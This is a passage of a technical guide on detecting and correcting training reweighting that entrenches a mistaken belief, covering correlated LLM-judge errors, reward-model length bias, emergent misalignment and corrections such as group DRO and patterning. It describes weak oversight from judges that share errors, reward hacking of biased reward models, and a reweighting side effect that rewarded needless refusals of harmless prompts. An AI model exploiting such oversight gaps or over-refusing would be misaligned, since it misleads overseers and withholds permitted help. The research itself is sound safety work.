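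The safest way to find contrary cases is to label a random sample and compare the labels with the belief. If the belief is wrong in 5% of cases, 4,000 labels yield about 200 contrary cases. Searching only among examples with low agreement scores takes fewer labels, but it misses cases where the existing label repeats the belief's mistake.

A developer who suspects a particular bias can write test cases that target it, but these cases cannot reveal biases the developer did not think to test for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used targeted cases to test for bias toward features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The preference models it tested contradicted the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those on vagueness and jargon.

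Reference labels contain errors too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that measuring several judges against one noisy reference makes the reference's errors look like an error that all the judges share. The paper's correction uses two references with independent errors, and it is most credible when the two work differently, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge model.

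### Why a similar judge gives false comfort

Another language model is the cheapest source of labels, but its agreement proves little if it makes the same mistakes as the trained model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

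$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%, and disagreement exposes about half.

Real correlations are often at least that high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

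Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that all nine judges in their study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This bias can reverse a ranking. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

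Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judgements from smaller open models was worth 3.5. Combining leading and open models gave more independent evidence than leading models alone, although the majority vote of the three leading judges was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel.

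Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. However, the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a standard test of reward models.

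Choosing a judge from another model family does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to detect true claims. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built specifically for decisions.

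These studies mostly compared models that had not trained on each other's judgements. A model trained on data that a scorer weighted has an additional reason to share the scorer's errors. A judge similar to that scorer may rate the model as improved when it has only moved closer to the scorer's belief. The evaluation of Selective DPO had the same risk. A judge model can still do much of the labelling if the developer first measures its errors on a small set of verified cases, including some that contradict the belief.

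### Step 2: Report two accuracies

The developer should report accuracy separately for cases where the belief is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the belief is right about 900 of them. The table compares a model trained with equal weights, one trained with agreement weights, and the belief itself.

| | Belief right (900 cases) | Belief wrong (100 cases) | All cases | Agreement with the belief |
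|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| Agreement weights | 96% | 30% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| The belief alone | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises by 2.4 points while accuracy on contrary cases halves. A judge that shared the belief would treat the last column as accuracy and report an improvement of 8.4 points.

The change in overall accuracy depends on how common contrary cases are in the test set. In this example, the weighted model gains 6 points where the belief is right and loses 30 where it is wrong, so its overall accuracy rises if contrary cases make up less than a sixth of the test set. The weighted model will therefore score higher than the unweighted one on a benchmark with few contrary cases, even if such cases are common in use.

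A drop in the second column is reliable only if it is based on enough cases. With 100 contrary cases, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and with 25 it is about 10. Low accuracy on contrary cases doesn't prove entrenchment, because those cases may be harder. The comparison with equal weights shows how much of the problem the weighting added.

### Stress tests of labelling without answers

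The February 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues covered two problems besides the misleadingly prominent features described earlier. They argued that ordinary benchmarks make methods for labelling without correct answers look too good, because truth is usually the most prominent feature in the data, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties.

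Some of the methods used only unlabelled examples of the hard task, while others used labelled examples of a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers. All of them involved asking a pretrained Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whether a statement was true, without letting it reason first.

The simplest methods prompted the model with no examples, examples with random labels, or examples with its own earlier labels (bootstrapping, the substitute for ICM mentioned earlier), and read the answer from its output. The rest fitted a *probe*, a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. One probe was fitted to give confident, opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. Another used the direction in which the activations for those pairs differed most. A third was trained on the number comparisons.

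The researchers also tried two remedies of their own: training one probe on both the easy and the unlabelled data, and combining 128 or 256 probes. Models and probes given correct labels provided an upper limit for comparison.

A random endorsement lowered most methods' scores on mathematics problems by more than 10 points, but a change of grammatical tense lowered most of them by less than 2. The methods that resisted a misleading feature also differed between datasets, with some combinations of probes doing so on the political statements and bootstrapping doing so on the online comments. A developer without correct labels couldn't have known which method to trust.

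The test of imbalance used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data. At 99% and 100%, no method that used this data scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Imbalance cannot affect the probe trained on number comparisons, which scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a companion article, reports that scores were already low on balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

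An imbalance between correct and wrong training solutions did not always make the probes less accurate. On the mathematics problems, two kinds of probe got worse when every training solution was correct, but did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes to remove the information the probes needed.

For questions without an answer, they mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. They measured this as

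$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of truth scores for the mathematics and $X$ is an equal mixture of scores from both subjects. If a method treats the two subjects alike, the result is 50%. If it gives every opinion the same intermediate score, the result approaches 100%.

No method without correct labels for the task reached 60%, even though some scored over 0.8 at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods learned only to tell mathematics from politics.

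No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and the two remedies helped only in some cases. Some features of the tests made high scores easier to get. The researchers used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". In the command data, 58% of the safe sequences contained a command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did, so a method could have scored well only by recognising that model's style.

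The study did not cover the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, or methods that fine-tune the model, so these might do better. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, a test set for a weighted run should include all three conditions: misleading features that vary independently of the truth, realistic proportions of right and wrong answers, and some questions that the model should be unsure about.

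### Step 3: Audit what the weights suppressed

A test set shows how the model behaves but not which evidence reweighting removed or downplayed. To identify that evidence, the developer has auditors sort a random sample of the discarded and downweighted examples by the four reasons for disagreement: a wrong label, a case too hard for the model, an ambiguous question or a mistaken belief. The auditors should not see the scores or weights, which would suggest an answer.

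Suppose a filter discarded 100,000 examples, and auditors find 12 contrary cases in a sample of 200 of them. The filter removed an estimated 6,000 contrary cases, with a 95% range of roughly 3,500 to 10,000. If the auditors had found none, there could still be as many as 1,500. The type of case matters as much as the number. Cases scattered over many subjects suggest a modest loss, but if all 12 concern one subject, the filter may have removed most of the evidence against the belief on that subject.

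Auditors need to be able to mark an example as having no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements between annotators came from causes such as unclear tasks and different tastes in style, rather than carelessness. An audit that labeled one side of every disagreement wrong would overstate the errors in both the data and the belief. Auditors can confirm an example's label by reading it, but only further training can show whether the model can learn from it.

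The examples with high weights need an audit too, because some may contain the same errors as the prior belief. Random checks are inefficient if such errors are rare. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. When the training and test claims came from the same dataset, 31–48% of the tenth it ranked most suspect were false, compared with 5–18% of a random selection. The classifier ranked claims much less accurately on datasets it had not been trained on, so a developer would need verified labels from the same kind of data as the examples being audited.

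### Step 4: Change the starting point or the scorer

If an error comes from a particular scorer, it should become less common when the developer sets the weights with a different scorer. If it comes from the starting model, it should become less common in a run that starts from another model but uses the same data and weights. The developer should make these changes one at a time and include a run that weights all the data equally. If the error is just as common in that run, it has some cause other than the weighting.

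The new scorer has to be substantially different from the old one. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges that differed only in their random training seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, while the correlation between different models' errors averaged 0.24.

A scorer can also inherit errors from the model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, all based on either Llama or Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models.

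They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical preference data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. Collecting new preferences and retraining a reward model from the same base model might therefore leave most of its bias in place. The question about the greatest thing has no correct answer, so the study shows that tendencies can persist, but not that they are errors.

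This step is easier to interpret when the error disappears, because that suggests whatever the developer changed was the cause. If the error remains, the labels may be wrong, the cases may be too hard, or the old and new scorers may fail in the same way.

### Step 5: Add correct contrary examples

The last step measures how much evidence it takes to correct the model. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed a test of this kind for models that did well on a standard dataset but badly on a specially written "challenge" set. They trained each model a little further on examples from the challenge set, then tested it on both sets.

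If the model improves on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy, the original data probably lacked the necessary examples. One model needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on sentences with a distracting phrase added, such as "and false is not true". If neither score changes, as happened with spelling errors, the model probably cannot learn such cases. If the original accuracy falls, the two sets may conflict, or the model may have learned a shortcut. On a set meant to test numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the gap but lowered the original accuracy. Three simple rules could answer over 80% of the questions in that set.

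To test for entrenchment, the developer should do two runs, one that gives the contrary examples full weight and one that adds them to the data before scoring, so that the weighting can discount them like any others. In the earlier example of 100 identical cases, 60 had the correct label A and 40 had the wrong label B. The table shows how many extra A examples the model would need before it answered A.

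| Weight of contrary cases | Extra examples at full weight | Extra examples through the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 341 |
| 0 | 41 | no number is enough |

A large difference between the two counts is direct evidence of entrenchment, because the model can learn the correction but the training process suppresses it. If both counts are large, the weighting isn't the main obstacle. Real networks won't give such exact numbers, so a developer could try 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and plot accuracy on held-out contrary cases.

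The experiment needs a control run with the same amount of ordinary data, since any further training can change a model. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows how to design one. Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary chats and bad medical advice, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Of its coherent answers, 28.5% were misaligned. The table shows the rate after Epifano deleted part of the bad advice or replaced it with correct answers.

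| Share of bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting bad examples barely helped, so a test that only removes suspect data could make an error look harder to correct than it is. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and then adding correct answers to other medical questions lowered the rate to 23.1%, so part of the benefit came from good medical data in general. Each result averages only three runs, and the difference at 10% could be chance. Language models scored the answers, and three of them agreed closely, but this is weaker confirmation if judges tend to make the same errors.

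A quick correction can also be misleading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, even when the examples came from a different subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) saw similarly fast recoveries but traced them largely to the lengths of the training responses. With the lengths evened out, recovery was much less immediate. The added examples should therefore match the rest of the data in length and style. Their correct labels should also be balanced, or the model may learn to give the most common one.

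### Errors that no available source can reveal

All five steps need a source that is right where the belief is wrong. If every source makes the same mistake, the test set will contain it as a correct answer, the auditors will approve it, and the examples added in the last step will reinforce it.

Afrin and Shihab prove that more scores from the same judges cannot solve this. Suppose every judge gives a flattering response 8 points and a frank one 6. The judges may be right, or the flattering response may deserve 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases. In general, adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

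Disagreement between judges has the same limitation. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of models that simulate users in different countries, found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators. Adding the same error to every simulator does not change how much they disagree, so low disagreement is not evidence that the common error is small.

Checking models' answers for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that accept both claims must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers contain no contradiction and the check misses the error. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and also both accept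 the true one in 6 of those, the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers for a tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

If the test finds no entrenched error, that shows only that the available sources did not reveal one. Sources that work in different ways, such as a calculation, an experiment and a later outcome, are less likely to share a mistake than several models or several groups of raters. A developer who keeps the discarded examples and their scores can repeat the test when a new source becomes available.

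## Weighting examples against the belief

If the weights caused an entrenched error, the easiest correction is to remove them. A developer who kept the discarded examples can retrain with equal weights, so that the evidence against the belief counts in full again. This is not enough if most labels repeat the belief's mistake, or if the model would learn the mistaken rule anyway because the rule is simple. The developer can then give examples that contradict the belief more weight than others, but must first find them, and an unreliable search method can do more harm than the original error.

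Some corrections penalize agreement in the reward, use reference data or alternating rewards in a repeated loop, or adjust the outputs after training. These methods don't change the weights of individual examples.

### Repeating what a first model gets wrong

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used a first model's mistakes to find contrary cases. They trained a model briefly, collected the training examples it misclassified, and trained a second model on data that repeated those examples many times. The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained network fits nearly every example, leaving few mistakes to collect.

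One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is an easy but unreliable cue. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images but accounted for 19% of the first model's mistakes.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and misleading cue on which a model does worst. The last column shows group DRO, an older method that uses more information.

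| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The cost was a drop of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points in average accuracy compared with ordinary training.

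Most of the repeated examples came from outside the worst group, but this did little harm because their labels were mostly correct. The benefit came from changing the mix of groups, and the choice of examples within each group hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced each selected bird image with a random one from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points.

The method needs group labels in the validation set, though not in the training data, because the developer uses them to choose the length of the first run and the number of copies. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images were enough, but with half as many, accuracy on the worst group fell to 76.0%. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. A developer therefore still has to know which cue might mislead the model.

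### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large networks, requires a group label on every training example. It minimises the average loss of whichever group $g$ currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta) \mid g\right]$$

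In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and increases it while that group's loss is high.

Group DRO can fail with large networks for the same reason that fixed weights can lose their effect. If a network fits every training example, no group has a high loss, so there is nothing to rebalance. On the hair-colour task, group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training reached 37.8%.

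Giving small groups more weight worked almost as well as group DRO on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, however, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with weights inversely proportional to group size, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. A group's size is a poor guide to how much extra weight it needs, and fixed weights keep emphasising a small group after the model has learned it.

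### When the mistakes are bad labels

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured the damage by flipping some of the training labels at random. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Labels flipped | Birds, ordinary | Birds, Just Train Twice | Hair, ordinary | Hair, Just Train Twice |
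|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 48.7% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 47.7% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 48.0% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 48.5% | 15.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the second model in Just Train Twice classified only 10.7% of all the bird images correctly. Guessing would get half right, so the model must have learned nearly the opposite of the correct answers.

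The figures probably overstate the danger for a careful developer. Oh and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, ran Just Train Twice with its original set-up. Using a single copy of each misclassified example is the same as ordinary training, so a developer who retuned the number of copies on a clean validation set should be able to avoid most of the collapse.

The same weighting can help at one noise level and harm at another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model can distinguish 900 ordinary cases, where the belief is right, from 100 contrary cases, where it is wrong. The annotators partly share the belief, so they mislabel 60 of the contrary cases in line with it and label the other 40 correctly. With equal weights, the model gets the ordinary cases right and the contrary cases wrong, for an accuracy of 90%.

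The developer now doubles the weight of every example whose label disagrees with the belief. In the contrary cases, the correct labels count for 80 against 60, so the model learns the right answer. In the ordinary cases, the labels that disagree are the annotators' random mistakes, and the result depends on how common these are:

| Random mistakes in ordinary cases | Weight of wrong labels | Weight of correct labels | Accuracy on all 1,000 cases |
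|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 855 | 100% |
| 40% | 720 | 540 | 10% |

Doubling the weight therefore corrects the last 100 cases when the noise is 5%, but makes the model wrong about all 900 ordinary cases when the noise is 40%.

For a noise rate $\eta$, a weight $r$ on the disagreeing examples works if

$$1.5 < r < \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The lower limit is 1.5, the ratio of the 60 wrong labels to the 40 correct ones in the contrary cases. The upper limit is 19 at 5% noise and 4 at 20%. At 40% noise it is also 1.5, so no weight works.

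The developer can estimate the noise by checking the labels on a random sample of the disagreeing examples. At 5% noise, 47% of them have correct labels, but only 10% do at 40% noise. The calculation also assumes that a visible feature separates the two kinds of case. Without one, the model would have to give all 1,000 cases the same answer, and no weight could correct only the contrary cases.

The rival method repeats examples on which the first model is uncertain, regardless of their labels. In a simplified setting, Oh and colleagues prove that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than others to have wrong labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the method still reached 81.8% accuracy on the worst group of birds and 77.8% on the worst group for hair colour. But if the first model is confidently wrong about a class of cases, its uncertainty on them will be low and the method won't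 repeat them.

### Length and formatting bias

Contrary cases can be hard to identify from labels alone, as with reward models that favour long responses. In the public datasets that Wang and colleagues cite, judges picked the longer response in 56–63% of pairs. Some of those choices are right, because longer answers often contain more useful information, but others reflect a preference for length.

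*RM-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark that separates the two. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Both responses come in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons for each prompt, which fall into three splits:

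| Split | Style of the correct response | Effect of favouring length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Longer or more formatted than the incorrect one | Helps |
| Normal | Same as the incorrect one | None |
| Hard | Shorter or less formatted than the incorrect one | Hurts |

In one of the benchmark's comparisons, a reward model with 13 billion parameters scored 81% on Easy and 8% on Hard. Another from the same series, trained on different preference data, scored 32% on Easy and 94% on Hard. The direction of the bias can therefore vary between reward models, so a developer should measure it before correcting it.

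### Patterning

Patterning is a method for calculating which training examples to reweight to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. Wang and colleagues used it to correct a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 74,508 preference pairs with equal weights, then estimated how extra weight on each pair would change the loss on Easy, Normal and Hard, a quantity they call a *susceptibility*.

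Retraining the model once for each pair would cost far too much. The researchers instead sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the data well. Let $\phi_i$ be a version's loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ its loss on pair $j$, and $L$ its average training loss. The susceptibility is a covariance across the versions:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L)$$

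This is closely related to the covariance identity for weighted data, with versions of the model in place of training examples. Extra weight on a pair favours the versions that fit that pair well. If those versions also do well on Hard, the extra weight should lower the loss on Hard.

For example, suppose that in half the versions the loss on a pair is 0.1 below the average training loss and the loss on Hard is 0.8. In the other half, the pair's loss is 0.1 above it and the loss on Hard is 1.0. The covariance is 0.01, so the susceptibility is −0.01, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard.

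The next step runs the calculation in reverse. The developer chooses a target $d\mu$, the desired change in each loss, and solves for the weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest set of weight changes that would produce the target if their effects added up. Suppose there are three pairs and one split, with susceptibilities of −2, 1 and 1 and a target of −0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the combined effect is $-2(0.2) + 1(-0.1) + 1(-0.1) = -0.6$.

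Wang and colleagues chose a target of $(2, -1, -2)$, which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard. The formula gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and used the absolute values of the weights. At the strength they used, the effects of the weights are no longer additive, so the theory suggests only a direction for the change, and they had to test whether it worked.

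They then retrained the reward model with the new weights. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. The last column shows results for a second target, which sets separate goals for five kinds of prompt. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

| Test | Equal weights | Three goals | Fifteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
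| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| All of RM-Bench | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but overall accuracy did not improve. The new weights mostly replaced errors that favoured the more elaborate response with errors that favoured the plainer one. If the correct response is more elaborate in 60% of pairs and plainer in 40%, accuracy falls by 2.7 points, because the loss on Easy outweighs the gain on Hard.

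The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because a language model trained against a reward model will exploit any preference for length. Wang and colleagues did not train such a language model, so nobody knows how much shorter or better its answers would be. Accuracy on Hard also rose unevenly, by 36 points for chat but by only 0.3 for code.

A simpler correction for length did worse. In a single run, the researchers set the weights by the difference in length alone, with about the same overall strength. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard but fell to 46.3% on Easy, and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. The researchers did not tune this version, so a weaker correction might do better. Adjusting scores after training can overcorrect in the same way. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a length correction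 that raised one reward model's accuracy on Hard from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on Easy from 88.4% to 59.6%.

### Tracing the damage to safety prompts

The three-goal weights reduced accuracy most on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer rather than a refusal. On the Easy versions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

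Helpful answers are usually much longer than refusals, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the correction for length had removed the training pairs that discourage needless refusals. They searched for pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response had more than twice as many words. They found 2,112, with an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The weight was negative in 27% of them, so the retraining rewarded the refusal. Almost all the pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset.

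To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained the model. Accuracy on the Easy versions recovered to 83.0%, and the improvement on Hard remained. The changed weights on these pairs therefore accounted for about two thirds of the drop on Easy. An advantage of weighting individual examples is that a developer can read the examples behind a side effect and change only their weights.

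The fifteen-goal target set separate goals for these prompts and nearly eliminated the damage, with accuracy on their Easy versions falling by only 1.7 points. However, it reversed the labels of 18% of the pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Because it aimed to close the gap between Easy and Hard, it also reduced the weight of a large group of apparently sound pairs that helped on Easy more than on Hard.

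RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither was a fully independent check. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but a developer can reuse them. The same weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and by 13.6 points in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family.

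### Lowering the weight of biased judgements

A developer who doesn't have a benchmark like RM-Bench could ask a language model which judgements look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this with errors such as anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first piece of information. A judge model estimates the probability $D_i$ that the choice in pair $i$ reflects a cognitive bias. The estimate sets a coefficient

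$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the coefficient falls around it. This $\beta_i$ is unrelated to the constant $\beta$ in DPO. With the settings for the larger of their two datasets, $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$, the coefficient is 0.95 when $D_i$ is 0.3 and only 0.05 when it is 0.5, so the rule is close to a filter.

The coefficient multiplies the difference in rewards inside the loss:

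$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

With a low coefficient, the reward model predicts a nearly random choice between the two responses, so the pair has little effect on training. Multiplying the loss by the same number has a slightly different effect. If the chosen response already scores 3 points higher, a coefficient of 0.1 pushes the rewards apart about nine times as hard as a loss weight of 0.1 would, because the model still predicts only a weak preference from that gap.

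Horter and colleagues simulated biased annotators. For each question, the training data contained one pair that preferred the correct answer and three that preferred the biased one. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly on 2,900 test questions. Before training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

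| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed coefficient of 1 | Coefficient set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct label needs more than three times the weight of each biased label to outweigh them. Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 failed as badly as 1 because they did not change the ratio. On a smaller dataset, the researchers also tried scoring how likely a question was to provoke bias, regardless of the annotator's answer. That failed too, because it lowered the weight of correct and biased labels equally.

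The judge's estimate is a prior belief, and the method gives more weight to labels that agree with it. The results depended heavily on whether the judge was right. For 21 of the 29 kinds of bias in the large dataset, the judge's accuracy exceeded 85%, and the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 points. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by no more than one point.

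For some kinds of bias, the judge tended to mark the correct answer as the biased one. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each kind to find where this happened, and reversed the judge's scores for those kinds. Without those verified examples, the method would have lowered the weight of the correct labels. They also added random noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the weights should still do more good than harm even when the judge was right only 57% of the time. That calculation covers random errors, but not the consistent errors of a judge that shares the annotators' bias.

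The experiment also favoured the method because every training pair contained one biased answer and one correct answer. In ordinary preference data, most pairs may involve no such bias, so a judge could mistakenly lower the weight of many sound labels. The study did not measure how often that would happen.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can identify and how many labels they can verify.

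| Method | What the developer must be able to identify | Checked examples in the experiments | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Groups in a validation set | 119 were enough on Waterbirds | Repeats mislabelled examples |
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Group labels for the whole training set | Needs strong regularisation |
| Patterning | A behaviour that a benchmark can measure | 1,327 prompts | Harms cases the target overlooks |
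| Judge-set coefficients | Biases that a judge model can recognise | 20 for each kind of bias | The judge shares the bias |

If labels are noisy and the developer can name the groups, group DRO is a better starting point than Just Train Twice, because it does not single out individual examples with high losses. If the bias can be varied separately from correctness, as length can, patterning gives finer control. Sycophancy may be harder to separate from correctness, since agreeing with a user is often correct. A judge model is the easiest method to apply to a new bias, but the developer should first check it on verified examples of that bias, including some where the answer the bias favors is right.

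A weaker correction may offer a better trade-off, so the developer should compare several correction strengths on the independent test cases described earlier. A milder version of patterning raised accuracy on Hard by 9.2 points and lowered it on Easy by 6.8, with almost no change on RewardBench 2.

Weighting cannot add evidence that the data lack. If only 20 examples contradict the belief, giving each a weight of 50 makes them count as much as 1,000 others, but the model still trains on only 20 different cases and may memorise them. The smallest group in the Waterbirds dataset had 56 training images. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' models, accuracy on that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

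New data are better when contrary cases are this rare, when an audit shows that no safe weight exists, or when those cases have no correct labels. The data must come from a source that doesn't share the belief.

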